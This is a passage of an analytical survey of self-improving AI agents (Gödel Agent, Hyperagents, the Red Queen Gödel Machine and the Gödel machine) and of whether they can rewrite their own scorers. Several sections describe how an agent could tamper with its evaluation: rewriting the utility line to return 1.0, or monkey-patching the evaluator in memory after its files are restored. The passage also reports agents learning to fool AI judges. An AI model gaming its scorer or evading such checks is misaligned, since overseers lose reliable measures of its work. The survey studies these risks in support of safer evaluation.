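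$$\big(\pi_{t+1},\, I_{t+1}\big) = I_t\big(\pi_t,\, I_t,\, r_t,\, g\big)$$

The score $r_t$ comes from $U$ as before, and $g$ is the goal in words, such as solving the problems as accurately as possible. STOP's improver also rewrites itself, but STOP scores each improver by its meta-utility. In Gödel Agent, $r_t$ measures only the policy. Gödel Agent has no direct score for changes to its improver, so it has to judge them from later scores or from the code.

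The first improver, which people write, gives a language model four actions:

1. Inspect itself, which means reading the current code of both the policy and the improver.
2. Interact with the environment by calling $U$ to score the current policy.
3. Update itself by replacing any of that code.
4. Continue improving by calling the main function again.

The main function gives the model the agent's code, the latest score and the goal. The model returns a list of actions, and the function carries them out in order. When it reaches the fourth action, it calls itself. An earlier action may already have replaced the main function, in which case the next round runs on a different improver.

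All of this happens inside a single running program. Python stores each function in memory under a name, and a program can attach a new function to an old name while it is running, a technique called monkey patching. If the agent attaches a new function to the name "solver", the next evaluation uses the new solver without a restart. The agent also reads its own code by looking up the functions and variables in memory. Because the program making an edit depends on the code it is editing, a bad edit can end the run.

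Yin and colleagues gave the first version of the agent some extra aids, then removed each kind to measure its contribution. With all of them, the agent scored 64.2% on MGSM, a benchmark of school mathematics in several languages. Without an action for writing out an analysis before doing anything, it scored 50.8%. Without error handling, which stops a failed list of actions and passes the error message to the next round, it scored 49.4%. People had designed these two aids, which helped the most, although the system was meant to do without human design. Removing the tools for running code and calling a language model lowered the score less, because the agent could write replacements.

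### Whether Gödel Agent could edit its scorer

Neither $U$ nor $g$ has a subscript $t$ in the equations, so as written, the utility function and the goal are the same in every round. But Yin and colleagues describe Gödel Agent as the first self-improving agent in which "the utility function is autonomously determined by LLMs", and contrast it with STOP on this point. This description is hard to reconcile with the equations, or with the experiments, where the score was the agent's performance on questions with known answers.

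The code lets the agent change more than the equations do. When the program starts, it collects all of the agent's code, including the main function and the function that carries out actions. The action function contains the line that calls $U$ and stores the result as $r$. Since the agent can replace this function, it could leave $U$ unchanged but rewrite that line to set $r$ to 1.0. The improver would then no longer receive the utility function's result.

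The goal prompt does little to discourage the agent from editing its own evaluation. It gives the agent "complete autonomy" and full access to global variables, functions and modules. It tells the agent to avoid unnecessary changes, keep the interface of every function, and run an evaluation only after it has successfully modified the solver, but none of these restrictions forbids editing the evaluation. In the public repository, Yin and colleagues keep the evaluation scripts in the same folder as the agent's main module, and users choose a task by editing that module.

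Neither the prompt nor this layout prevents the agent from changing its scorer. The code could still contain a check that rejects certain edits, but if the check ran in the same program, it would be in memory that the agent can rewrite.

The published results do not appear to come from tampering. Yin and colleagues measured final performance on test questions separate from those that guided the search, and they published the best policy for each benchmark. All four are ordinary scaffolds. The one for mathematics asks GPT-3.5 for five step-by-step answers, tells it to verify each step, and returns the most common answer. This is good evidence about the final policies, but not about what the agents did to the evaluation during the search.

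Gödel Agent also has less to gain from a false score than a system with an archive. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent with an inflated score would become a parent more often. Gödel Agent has only one line of descent, and no outside program selects which versions continue. If the agent replaced its score with 1.0, it would lose the feedback it needs to improve. The greater danger is an accident, such as an edit that leaves out the hardest questions, because no outside check would catch it.

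### What Gödel Agent achieved

GPT-4o made the improvements, and GPT-3.5 answered the questions. Every run started from a simple prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Yin and colleagues ran the process six times on each benchmark under two sets of rules. The first required the agent to keep using GPT-3.5 for the tasks and barred it from accessing the internet, while the second had no restrictions.

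| Benchmark | Starting prompt | Gödel Agent, GPT-3.5 only | Gödel Agent, no restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 64.2 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| School mathematics in several languages | 28.0 | 64.2 | 90.6 |
| Questions from many subjects | 65.4 | 70.9 | 87.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 29.2 | 34.9 | 55.7 |

On mathematics, the restricted agent did much better than Meta Agent Search, which scored 53.4. On the other benchmarks, it led by 1.5 points or less. A run of thirty rounds on all four benchmarks cost about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search. These are 2024 results with old models, and even then the lead in mathematics was weak evidence for an editable improver, because Meta Agent Search reached 67.5 when it started with an empty archive.

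Yin and colleagues tested the reliability of the process by running it 100 times on the mathematics benchmark. Performance dropped at some point in 92% of the runs, and the agent ended up worse than it started in 14%. In 4%, the run ended unexpectedly, usually because the agent had broken its own improvement code.

One of the printed policies shows how bad a temporary version can be. The sixth version of a mathematics solver stopped using a language model. It picked out the numbers in the problem, added them if the text contained "sum" or "total", and had similar rules for a few other English words. If it found none of these words, it answered 0. Such a program would fail almost every problem in another language. By the fourteenth version, the solver was calling the model again.

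Yin and colleagues see the recoveries as a sign of robustness, since the agent usually noticed a decline and changed direction or went back to an earlier version. But the agent made that decision with code it could also break. A fixed rule outside the agent could have kept the highest-scoring version, even if that was the original, and prevented most of the 14% of failures. Such a rule only works if the scores are trustworthy, so these failures are an argument for preventing the agent from editing at least the scorer and the selection rule.

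A smaller experiment used the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve its prompts, one agent replaced the language model with a short program that tried every combination, which solved all the puzzles. In runs that kept the model, checking answers with code added more than ten percentage points, and a second attempt informed by experience added more than fifteen. Yin and colleagues report a rise from 4% to 78% in one such case. Although the agents could rewrite everything, those with better starting policies progressed faster, and those with weaker ones never overtook Tree of Thought, a human-designed method that explores several lines of reasoning.

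### Improvement or a loophole

When Gödel Agent ran without restrictions, its score on mathematics rose from 64.2 to 90.6. Yin and colleagues found that this was mainly because the agent had started calling stronger models, such as GPT-4o. Whether this counts as self-improvement depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

If the goal is to get as many correct answers as possible at any price, calling a better model is a sensible improvement. If the goal is a better scaffold for a given model, it defeats the purpose of the comparison. Let $V(\theta, \Sigma)$ be the score of scaffold $\Sigma$ with model $\theta$, and let a prime mark the values after the search. The gain then has two parts:

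$$V(\theta', \Sigma') - V(\theta, \Sigma) = \big[V(\theta', \Sigma') - V(\theta', \Sigma)\big] + \big[V(\theta', \Sigma) - V(\theta, \Sigma)\big]$$

The first bracket is what the new scaffold adds to the stronger model. The second is the gain from putting the stronger model into the old scaffold. Separating them requires $V(\theta', \Sigma)$, the score of GPT-4o with the starting prompt. The comparison omits this score, so it does not show how much the new scaffold contributed.

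Yin and colleagues had deliberately removed the rule against this, so it would be unfair to call it reward hacking. It does show how much the rule had constrained the search. The utility function counts correct answers and ignores their cost, so switching to a more expensive model raises the score whenever that model answers more questions correctly. The restricted policies also specify the model by name in the solver's code, which the agent writes. Unless something outside the agent blocks calls to other models, the restriction holds only if the agent follows it. A designer could instead subtract the cost of each call from the score, which would let the agent use a stronger model when the extra correct answers are worth the money.

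### Hyperagents

Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, who had worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, considered one fixed part of that system a bottleneck. The system's agents rewrite their own code, but they choose what to change by following a fixed prompt written by people. This prompt asks for one way to improve the agent's coding ability, which is the wrong instruction for an agent that reviews scientific papers.

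The Darwin Gödel Machine's key assumption is that skill at the tasks carries over to self-improvement, which also becomes doubtful outside programming. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that learns to write better poems may not have learned anything about changing its own code.

Their answer is the hyperagent, a single editable program that contains both a task agent and a meta agent. The task agent solves the tasks, and the meta agent modifies the whole program, including itself. The change to the search is small. Let $a$ be the chosen parent, $\mathcal{A}$ the archive and $a_0$ the first agent. With a fixed meta agent, the first agent writes every child, whereas in Hyperagents the parent does:

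$$a' = \text{modify}_{a_0}(a, \mathcal{A}) \quad\text{becomes}\quad a' = \text{modify}_{a}(a, \mathcal{A})$$

Zhang and colleagues kept the first hyperagent simple. Its task agent calls a language model once and returns the reply. Its meta agent has a tool for running commands, another for editing files, and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code.

### Results by domain

On the Polyglot programming benchmark, the hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% in 80 rounds. The older Darwin Gödel Machine, which people had designed for programming, gained about as much and finished at 30.7%, so an editable meta agent brought no visible advantage in this domain.

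Zhang and colleagues expected a larger difference in other domains. In one, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In another, it wrote a reward function, a formula that defines which behaviour a simulated four-legged robot should learn. The robot had to walk forward during the search and raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The table gives the median score across five runs of 100 rounds each, on a scale from 0 to 1.

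| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the differences. A program that accepted nearly every paper was right about half the time, so a score of zero means the agent did not give its answers in the required format. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this for the starting agent. Most of the difference between 0.0 and 0.710 therefore comes from answering in the required format, and the rest comes from better judgment about papers.

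The fixed meta agent was also a weak baseline, since it had to use the one-sentence instruction for the whole run. In *HyperAgents*, a commentary on the published code, zby adds that the program gives this first meta agent the location of earlier results but leaves it out of the prompt to the language model. Unlike the fixed meta agent, a hyperagent can correct that omission. Comparing hyperagents with a Darwin Gödel Machine whose instructions people had adapted to each domain is a fairer test of the regress argument. The hyperagents had higher medians in both domains, but the differences were not statistically significant. An editable improver roughly matched careful human design without the human work, which is useful, but it did not clearly surpass that design.

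In the robot test, the hyperagents almost always wrote reward functions that made the robot jump, while the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often wrote ones that only made it stand tall.

The best evidence that the improvers got better comes from a task the hyperagents had not seen: grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the earlier runs, froze their meta agents, and used these to write new graders for 50 rounds. They measured the gain in test score from the starting grader to the best new one. The median gain was 0.0 with the original meta agent and 0.630 with the experienced ones. Transferring only the meta agent and keeping the original task agent gave a gain of 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so the improvement came mainly from the meta agent's experience.

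This advantage shrank in longer runs where the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience scored 0.640 and those without it scored 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. Experience apparently helped the system find a good grader sooner, but not a much better one.

The meta agents had written tools to track their own work. One recorded each generation's score and calculated whether the trend was upward. Another stored notes, such as that version 55 rejected too many papers and version 66 accepted 94% of them. A third warned when one answer dominated. One agent was accepting 99% of papers with an accuracy of 49%, and after the warning and a correction, its accuracy rose to 63%. These tools form a private scoring system inside the editable region. They influence what the meta agent tries next, but they do not produce the official scores.

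### What a hyperagent cannot change

Zhang and colleagues write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify every part of itself, including its evaluation. In their main experiments, they limited which parts the system could modify.

| Editable | Fixed |
|---|---|
| Prompts and the handling of replies | The evaluator |
| Tools | The task data |
| Memory and logs | The language model |
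| Error handling and control flow | The number of rounds |
| Number and order of model calls, within a time limit | The rule for selecting parents |

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for keeping parts of the system fixed: safety, preventing agents from gaming the evaluation, and keeping runs comparable. People who favour a fixed scorer give largely the same reasons, but Zhang and colleagues accept them as a practical necessity rather than a principle. They note that every real system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware, and that theirs leaves more of the system editable than earlier ones did. They hope to extend editing first to the search procedure and the evaluation, then to the computing environment, and eventually to the hardware.

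Hyperagents protects its evaluation code by undoing the meta agent's edits to it. According to Mintlify's *Task agent*, a documentation page for the Hyperagents code, the meta agent works on a copy of the whole repository, including the folder with the evaluation code. When it has finished, the system restores that folder to its original state before saving the changes.

The restored code then loads the new task agent and runs it inside its own Python program, so restoring the files does not by itself prevent the agent from changing the evaluation in memory, using the same monkey patching as Gödel Agent. Mintlify's *Evolution loop* describes another layer of separation, in which each round runs in a fresh container, a closed environment that the system deletes afterwards. But the evaluation runs in the same container as the agent.

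### Letting the agents select their parents

The selection rule is one part of the scoring set-up that Zhang and colleagues did open, in a separate trial. Their usual rule gives agent $i$, with score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children, the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - \alpha_{\text{mid}})}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the three best scores. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its weight. For example, if $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is 0.6, an agent that scores 0.6 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores only 0.4 but has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to try the weaker, unexplored agent.

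In the trial, the system began by choosing parents at random, and the agents could rewrite the code that made the choice. In every run they soon came up with a version of a well-known formula, the upper confidence bound:

$$\alpha_i + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n_i + 1}}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the rescaled value for agent $i$, $N$ is the total number of children, and $c$ sets how much the search favours agents with few children. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and recent agents, and some explored more widely when progress slowed.

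Zhang and colleagues found that the average test score across paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 with random selection throughout, 0.491 with the editable rule, and 0.532 with the usual rule. With five runs each, none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial shows that agents can take over this part of the search without ruining it, but it provides no reason to prefer their rule to a good human one.

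Zhang and colleagues think the agents' rules were too complicated and sensitive. The set-up may also have made good rules hard to find, because the system scores each agent on its tasks, not on the parents its rule selects. The most recently added agent always selects the parents, even if it is a poor agent. An agent with a bad rule wastes a round, but it can't raise its own score because the evaluator is fixed. In the published code, the editable rule is off by default, according to Mintlify's *Generate loop*.

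### Safety and the fixed evaluation

Zhang and colleagues list much the same safety precautions as for the Darwin Gödel Machine: closed containers, resource limits, logs and human oversight. The agents also had no general internet access and never saw the test tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that hiding the test tasks keeps their answers from leaking but does not stop agents from gaming the tasks used in the search.

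They also expect such precautions to become harder to maintain, because a system that modifies itself may change faster than people can check it. At some point people will have to decide how much to trust it without verifying every step. A less obvious risk is that the paper-review agents, which learned to predict human reviewers' decisions, would reproduce any bias in those decisions and perhaps strengthen it.

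Their proposed defences are mostly improvements to the evaluation: more varied measures, held-out tests, human oversight, and protocols that people update periodically. They conclude that as self-improving systems grow more powerful, safety will depend increasingly on how faithful and robust the evaluation is. The scorer therefore has a special status in the system, because a good scorer can expose a bad improver but not vice versa.

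Progress in these experiments levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be the reason. They propose letting the tasks and evaluators develop along with the agents, but their experiments do not test this.

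## The case for replacing the scorer during the search

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) tested a scorer that can change, which *Hyperagents* had only proposed. Their system can replace its scorer during the search, but only at set times and only with one that does better on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with known answers. The name comes from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place, which the biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed in 1973 for his hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

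### Why a fixed scorer may stop being useful

Once every candidate gets nearly full marks, the score no longer shows which one to build on. Iacob and colleagues saw this in a control experiment in which an agent wrote research papers and the same AI reviewer scored them throughout. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of the work, *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), Alex Iacob calls the test a ceiling that the agent cannot climb past.

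People can respond by writing harder tests, as the makers of programming benchmarks do. For work that no script can check, such as a research paper or a mathematical proof, they can use a learned scorer, which is a language model that judges the work in place of an explicit rule.

Learned scorers have biases. One AI reviewer in these experiments accepted 45% of the papers written by people and between 64% and 86% of those written by AI agents. Iacob and colleagues attribute the gap to self-preference, the known tendency of language models to favour text like their own. But no person read the AI-written papers, so some of the gap could reflect a real difference in quality.

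A system can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained language models on school mathematics with little room for reasoning, using their own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Zhou changed the models' weights rather than a scaffold, but a scaffold search that keeps whatever a judge passes also rewards exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

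### How the search replaces a scorer

Each entry in the archive is a workspace, a folder of code with its own meta agent. The meta agent can edit everything in the folder, including itself, as in the hyperagents of Zhang and colleagues. For research papers, the workspace also contains a writer and a reviewer. The search is meant to improve both, and a frozen copy of one reviewer is the official scorer for all the writers.

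A workspace's score is the average over its roles:

$$U_j(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{r}\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{d\in D_r} p_{r,d,j}(a)$$

Here $K$ is the number of roles, $D_r$ is the set of tasks for role $r$, and $p_{r,d,j}(a)$ is the chance that workspace $a$ succeeds at task $d$ in that role under official scorer $j$. For example, if the official reviewer accepts 40% of a workspace's papers, and the workspace's own reviewer correctly judges 80% of the labelled papers, the workspace scores 0.6. A new official reviewer could change the 40% but not the 80%.

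The search works as follows:

1. Freeze a copy of the current reviewer as the official scorer.
2. Search for a period called an epoch. Each step either edits a workspace into a new version or tests an existing one on one more task. The official scorer stays the same.
3. At the end of the epoch, compare the official reviewer with challengers from the archive on the anchor. For papers, the anchor consists of real submissions, half of which were accepted and half rejected.
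4. Make a cautious estimate of each reviewer's accuracy and promote the one with the highest estimate. In a tie, the official reviewer stays.
5. After a replacement, delete every record that depended on the old reviewer and recalculate the scores.
6. As an option, collect the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted, and reward reviewers in the next epoch for rejecting them.

The estimate in step 4 is cautious because a challenger that has judged only a few labelled papers may have been lucky. If a reviewer has been right $S$ times and wrong $F$ times, a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+F$ describes how plausible each possible accuracy is, and the system uses its fifth percentile as the estimate. A challenger that judges 9 of 10 papers correctly gets an estimate of about 0.64, while an official reviewer that judges 80 of 100 correctly gets 0.73 and stays in use.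 If the challenger reaches 90 of 100, its estimate rises to about 0.84 and it replaces the official reviewer.

The rule compares cautious estimates of the official reviewer's and the challenger's accuracy, but does not test the difference between them. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) therefore slightly overstate what it does in *who evaluates the evaluator*, a blog post about the system, when they write that it promotes a challenger only when the challenger is fairly certain to be better. An official reviewer with 8 correct verdicts out of 10 gets an estimate of 0.53. A challenger with 78 out of 100 gets 0.70 and would replace it, despite a lower observed accuracy.

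### Deleting the old reviewer's scores

Step 5 deletes only the records that depended on the old reviewer, so unit-test results and verdicts on the anchor remain. Without this step, the archive would mix scores that are not comparable, and the search could keep building on a writer that only the old reviewer scored highly.

Iacob and colleagues tested the effect of deleting old scores by keeping them in a control run. In that run, the rankings of workspaces before and after a reviewer replacement had a correlation of at least 0.90, so the new reviewer had little influence on the search. Deleting the old scores changed the ranking permanently, although the best line of descent survived.

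The system has to retest old workspaces to replace the deleted records. To limit this retesting, it can restrict scorer replacements to checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on evaluations. Over a search of $N$ evaluations, these replacements affect at most $2N$ records in total. If the checkpoints came at regular intervals, the total could grow with $N^2$.

### The adversarial pool

The papers collected in step 6 form an adversarial pool. A reward for rejecting them could produce a reviewer that rejects everything, so the comparison balances three rates:

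$$Q_P(e) = \tfrac{1}{2}p_+(e) + \tfrac{1}{4}p_-(e) + \tfrac{1}{4}r_P(e)$$

Here $p_+$ is the reviewer's accuracy on the good papers in the anchor, $p_-$ is its accuracy on the bad ones, and $r_P$ is the share of the pool it rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything or accepts everything scores 0.5.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that revising a scorer on outputs it has already selected may reinforce its blind spots. The adversarial pool instead uses those outputs as examples to reject. It is meant to catch papers that the old reviewer wrongly accepted, but the system has no labels showing which papers those are and treats every paper in the pool as a mistake.

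In the main experiment, this produced a reviewer that accepted 32% of papers by people and 29% to 31% of papers by the system's own writers. It was 80% accurate on held-out papers by people, compared with 84% for the reviewer selected before the pool was added. Iacob and colleagues consider the similar acceptance rates a correction of the bias, which is right only if the two groups of papers are about equally good.

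### How much accuracy a replacement can lose

Because the accuracies are estimates, the system may promote a reviewer that is really worse. Iacob and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Let $Q(e)$ be the true accuracy of reviewer $e$ on the anchor and $b(e)$ the system's estimate, and suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than $\eta$. The promoted reviewer has the highest estimate, so $b(\text{new}) \ge b(\text{old})$ and therefore

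$$Q(\text{new}) \;\ge\; b(\text{new}) - \eta \;\ge\; b(\text{old}) - \eta \;\ge\; Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta$$

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.02 and the official reviewer's true accuracy is 0.80. The system might estimate it at only 0.78. A challenger with an estimate just above 0.78 would win, and its true accuracy could be as low as 0.76. Five such replacements could lower the reviewer's true accuracy by 0.20 in total, to 0.60.

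Such a decline requires new errors at every checkpoint. For it to continue, a reviewer that won because its estimate was 0.02 too high would need an estimate 0.02 too low at the next checkpoint. If the estimates never changed, the official reviewer's estimate could only rise, and the total loss could not exceed 0.04 however many replacements there were. If the estimates had no error, each new reviewer would have to get at least one more case right than the one it replaced, so an anchor of 100 equally weighted cases would allow at most 100 replacements.

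An $\eta$ of 0.02 is optimistic for the anchors in these experiments, which had about 100 cases. A reviewer that is right about 80 of 100 papers gets a cautious estimate of 0.73, which is 0.07 too low. The practical risk is smaller than this error suggests, because the rule lowers the estimates of all well-tested reviewers by similar amounts. If two reviewers have judged the same number of papers, the one with more correct verdicts always gets the higher estimate.

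The adversarial pool weakens the guarantee because its contents change between epochs. This adds a loss to the bound equal to the largest difference the change makes to any reviewer's score. With or without this extra loss, the bound applies only to the measured cases and does not guarantee that the reviewer will judge the new papers the search produces well.

### Results with a changing evaluation

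Wang, Piękos and colleagues (*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, 2026) found that an agent's own benchmark score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so they choose which agent to modify by the pooled results of the agent and all its descendants. Iacob and colleagues build on this search, and their baseline applies it to hyperagents with a fixed scorer. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that the meta agent is editable in both the baseline and their own system, so comparing the two isolates the effect of letting the scorers evolve.

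| Task | Fixed evaluation | Changing evaluation | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long programming tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% | 28 held-out tasks, one search each |
| Polyglot, shorter programming tasks | 69.9% | 71.7% | 166 held-out tasks, one search each |
| Research papers accepted by AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% | 100 papers per writer, one search each |
| Olympiad proofs, graded from 0 to 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | 20 problems, three AI graders, one search each |
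| Reward design for a jumping robot | 0.306 | 0.365 | Five searches each |

Both programming benchmarks have tests, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine used an AI code reviewer as a second source of scores. On DeepSWE, its lead was two tasks, 23 solved against 21. The lead was one task when the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, worked at high effort instead of low. The search also used more tokens before it generated its best coder, 587 million compared with 429 million. On Polyglot, the lead was three tasks out of 166, and the search used fewer tokens.

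Repeating the search would show whether such small differences are due to luck, but few studies in this field do so. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving and found that only 22% evaluated two or more runs of the full loop.

Better reviewers probably don't explain the DeepSWE result either. The system replaced its code reviewer eleven times, and only the last reviewer could tell good patches from bad ones with any success. The earlier ones accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests. The search generated its best coder after three replacements, when the reviewers' verdicts still provided almost no information. The last reviewer may have affected which coders the search tested most, but it can't have guided the edits that produced the best coder.

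Another possible explanation is that work on the reviewer improved the coder directly. Of the accepted code changes, 83% affected shared code or both roles. Such an improvement would still be a benefit of evolving the two together, but would not depend on replacing the official scorer.

The last reviewer's results show that replacement can eventually help. On patches that both it and an earlier reviewer had judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, while the earlier reviewers accepted 85%. But it also accepted only 47% of the correct patches, compared with 89% for the earlier reviewers.

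### Papers, proofs and robots

The largest gain was in paper writing. Four AI reviewers judged 100 papers from each writer. Iacob and colleagues also measured how often each reviewer agreed with real decisions on held-out, human-written papers.

| AI reviewer | Agreement with real decisions | Papers accepted, fixed-scorer writer | Papers accepted, best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana, an existing human-designed reviewer | 63% | 1% | 5% |
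| Published Hyperagents reviewer | 73% | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-scorer search | 88% | 64% | 86% |
| Reviewer from the Red Queen search | 80% | 10% | 31% |
| Average acceptance | | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The best writer used about five times as many search tokens as the baseline writer, but another Red Queen writer reached 38.8% with almost the same number as the baseline. The gain remains when the system's own reviewer is left out of the panel, with averages of 25.7% and 43.7%.

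The rise from 21.8% to 40.5% is good evidence that the papers became more convincing to AI reviewers, but weak evidence that they became better, because all four reviewers on the panel used the same language model, GPT-5.5, and no human expert read the papers. Chen and colleagues explain that new tasks do not make a test independent if the judges share systematic errors with the judge that guided the search. Using different models may not be enough either. In Zhou's experiment, a strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that the model had learned to produce.

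The search with the fixed scorer also produced the reviewer that agreed most often with real decisions. This is a reason to doubt that replacing the scorer during the search generally produces more accurate reviewers, though reviewers found that way may still be better at judging AI-written papers, which those decisions do not cover.

The proof results are less dramatic. The system scores 4.33 with its own grader and 4.03 without it, compared with 3.60 for the fixed-scorer search and 4.08 for a pipeline designed by people. With only 20 problems, the margins of error are larger than these differences. A separate experiment with a different model compared the graders with human marks on 548 proofs. The full system's grader agreed with the human marks 67.3% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a version that could edit its graders but kept the official scorer fixed. That difference is well within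 the margin of error.

The robot experiment used the reward-design task from Hyperagents, with walking during the search and jumping in the final test. In one version, the walking task gained obstacles after 20 evaluations and wider ones after 50. Each search's best agent then wrote six reward functions for jumping. The average result was 0.365, compared with 0.306 when the walking task never changed. A result above about 0.35 counted as a jump. This is the best-replicated comparison, but people had set the schedule in advance and a fixed formula scored the robots. It therefore supports changing the tasks during a search but doesn't test whether a search should choose its own scorer.

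### Whether evaluation has moved inside the loop

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine as making evaluation part of the improvement loop rather than keeping it fixed. This is true of the reviewers, whose prompts, tools and code the meta agent can rewrite. But the labelled cases in the anchor, the replacement rule, the checkpoint schedule and the code that runs the whole process all stay fixed. The meta agent never sees the results on the validation cases.

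The system therefore still has a fixed outside check, one level above the scorer. STOP's meta-utility is a fixed function that scores improvers, whereas accuracy on the anchor, $Q$, is one that scores the scorers themselves. People decide what counts as correct at the top level, which is the usual way to avoid an infinite regress of judges.

The limits of a fixed scorer also apply at that level. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor would let the reviewers drift, and that even a good one limits them to the distinctions already in its labels. Conference decisions, for instance, are an imperfect measure of a paper's quality.

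Iacob and colleagues still have a reasonable case that replacing the reviewer during the search is a real gain. Past decisions can show whether a reviewer is accurate, but they can't provide a score for a paper that an agent has just written. A reviewer can score any number of new papers, and the same 100 labelled cases can help to select a better reviewer when the writing agents become too good for the current one to judge. In their blog post, Iacob and colleagues also propose using the labelled cases as a guardrail instead of a target. The search could then pursue goals that the labels don't cover, such as treating AI-written and human papers alike, as long as accuracy on the labelled cases stayed high.

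Iacob and colleagues' argument depends on accuracy on the anchor carrying over to the outputs of the search. On DeepSWE, it carried over only with the last reviewer. They expect the benefits to grow in longer searches with a series of stricter scorers, and the university's announcement calls the work preliminary for the same reason.

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Red Queen Gödel Machine to tasks without labels or benchmark scores. It completed 33.7% of the office workflow tasks, compared with 31.8% for a similarly adapted Huxley-Gödel Machine, and both completed 41.2% of the banking tasks. When the Huxley-Gödel Machine could use the real benchmark scores, it completed 42.6% of the office tasks and 56.4% of the banking tasks. Access to a trustworthy score helped far more than the ability to replace an unanchored one, although the searches lasted only three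 rounds per task, which gave the scorers little time to improve.

Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026) had more success without labels in *DUET*. Their system revises an agent and its grader in alternate rounds, and it outperformed two methods that used the benchmarks' own scorers. It also differed from them in other ways, such as searching the web for good practices before each revision. By default, the system uses a small labelled set to decide which versions to keep and when to stop, but the results were similar when Gao and colleagues removed this check and ran a fixed number of rounds. A search may therefore be able to make progress without this check, at least for a while. Gao and colleagues could confirm that progress only because the benchmarks had reliable scorers of their own.

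## Whether a change to the scorer is judged by the old score or the new one

The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets a new reviewer replace the old one only after comparing the two on an anchor of labelled cases. Without an anchor, a system that rewrites its own scorer can judge the change only by the old score or the new one. Theorists studied this choice long before language models could write scaffolds. They usually concluded that the old score should decide, but the agents they studied differ from a scaffold optimizer in important ways.

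### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed the theoretical machine that gave the Darwin Gödel Machine its name. It can rewrite all of its own software, and it starts with a problem solver, such as an ordinary learning algorithm, and a proof searcher that looks for useful rewrites. It also stores a set of axioms, statements that it may use in proofs without proving them. These describe the hardware, the initial program, what is known about the environment, the cost of each operation, and the utility function. A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect for the rest of its life:

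$$u(s, \text{Env}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\; s, \text{Env}\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's complete state, including its software, and $\text{Env}$ is the state of the environment. The reward at time $\tau$ is $r(\tau)$, the present time is $t$, and the machine's lifetime ends at $T$.

The proof searcher generates rewrites together with attempted proofs. It carries out a rewrite only after proving that

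$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{leave the software as it is})$$

The right-hand side is the value of leaving the software as it is. The machine would then continue searching, so this value already counts any better rewrite that the search might find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite that passes the test globally optimal, relative to the utility function and provided that the axioms are consistent. The left-hand side also counts everything the rewritten machine will do, including its own later rewrites, so a single proof covers all the levels of the regress that Gödel Agent and Hyperagents present as a concern.

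The utility function is part of the software, so the machine can rewrite it. Schmidhuber lets the machine change both the utility function and the inequality above, but only if it can prove that the new versions are better according to the old ones. A faster formula that gives the same values could pass, because it saves time that the machine can use to earn reward.

The machine would normally reject a rewrite that replaced its utility function with the constant 1. The old function counts the reward the machine will actually receive, and a machine with a constant utility function would stop improving in ways that earn reward. With the constant in place, the test for any further rewrite would be $1 > 1$, which is never true, so the machine could never change again. Schmidhuber also describes a version of the test with $\ge$ in place of $>$. That test would become $1 \ge 1$, and the machine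 would accept any rewrite.

The machine judges a change by its old utility function, even when the result looks strange. For example, if it can get the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible, it may delete its proof searcher to save time. The machine is also very cautious, since it has to ignore every improvement that it cannot prove, however useful.

### Three ways to value a change of utility function

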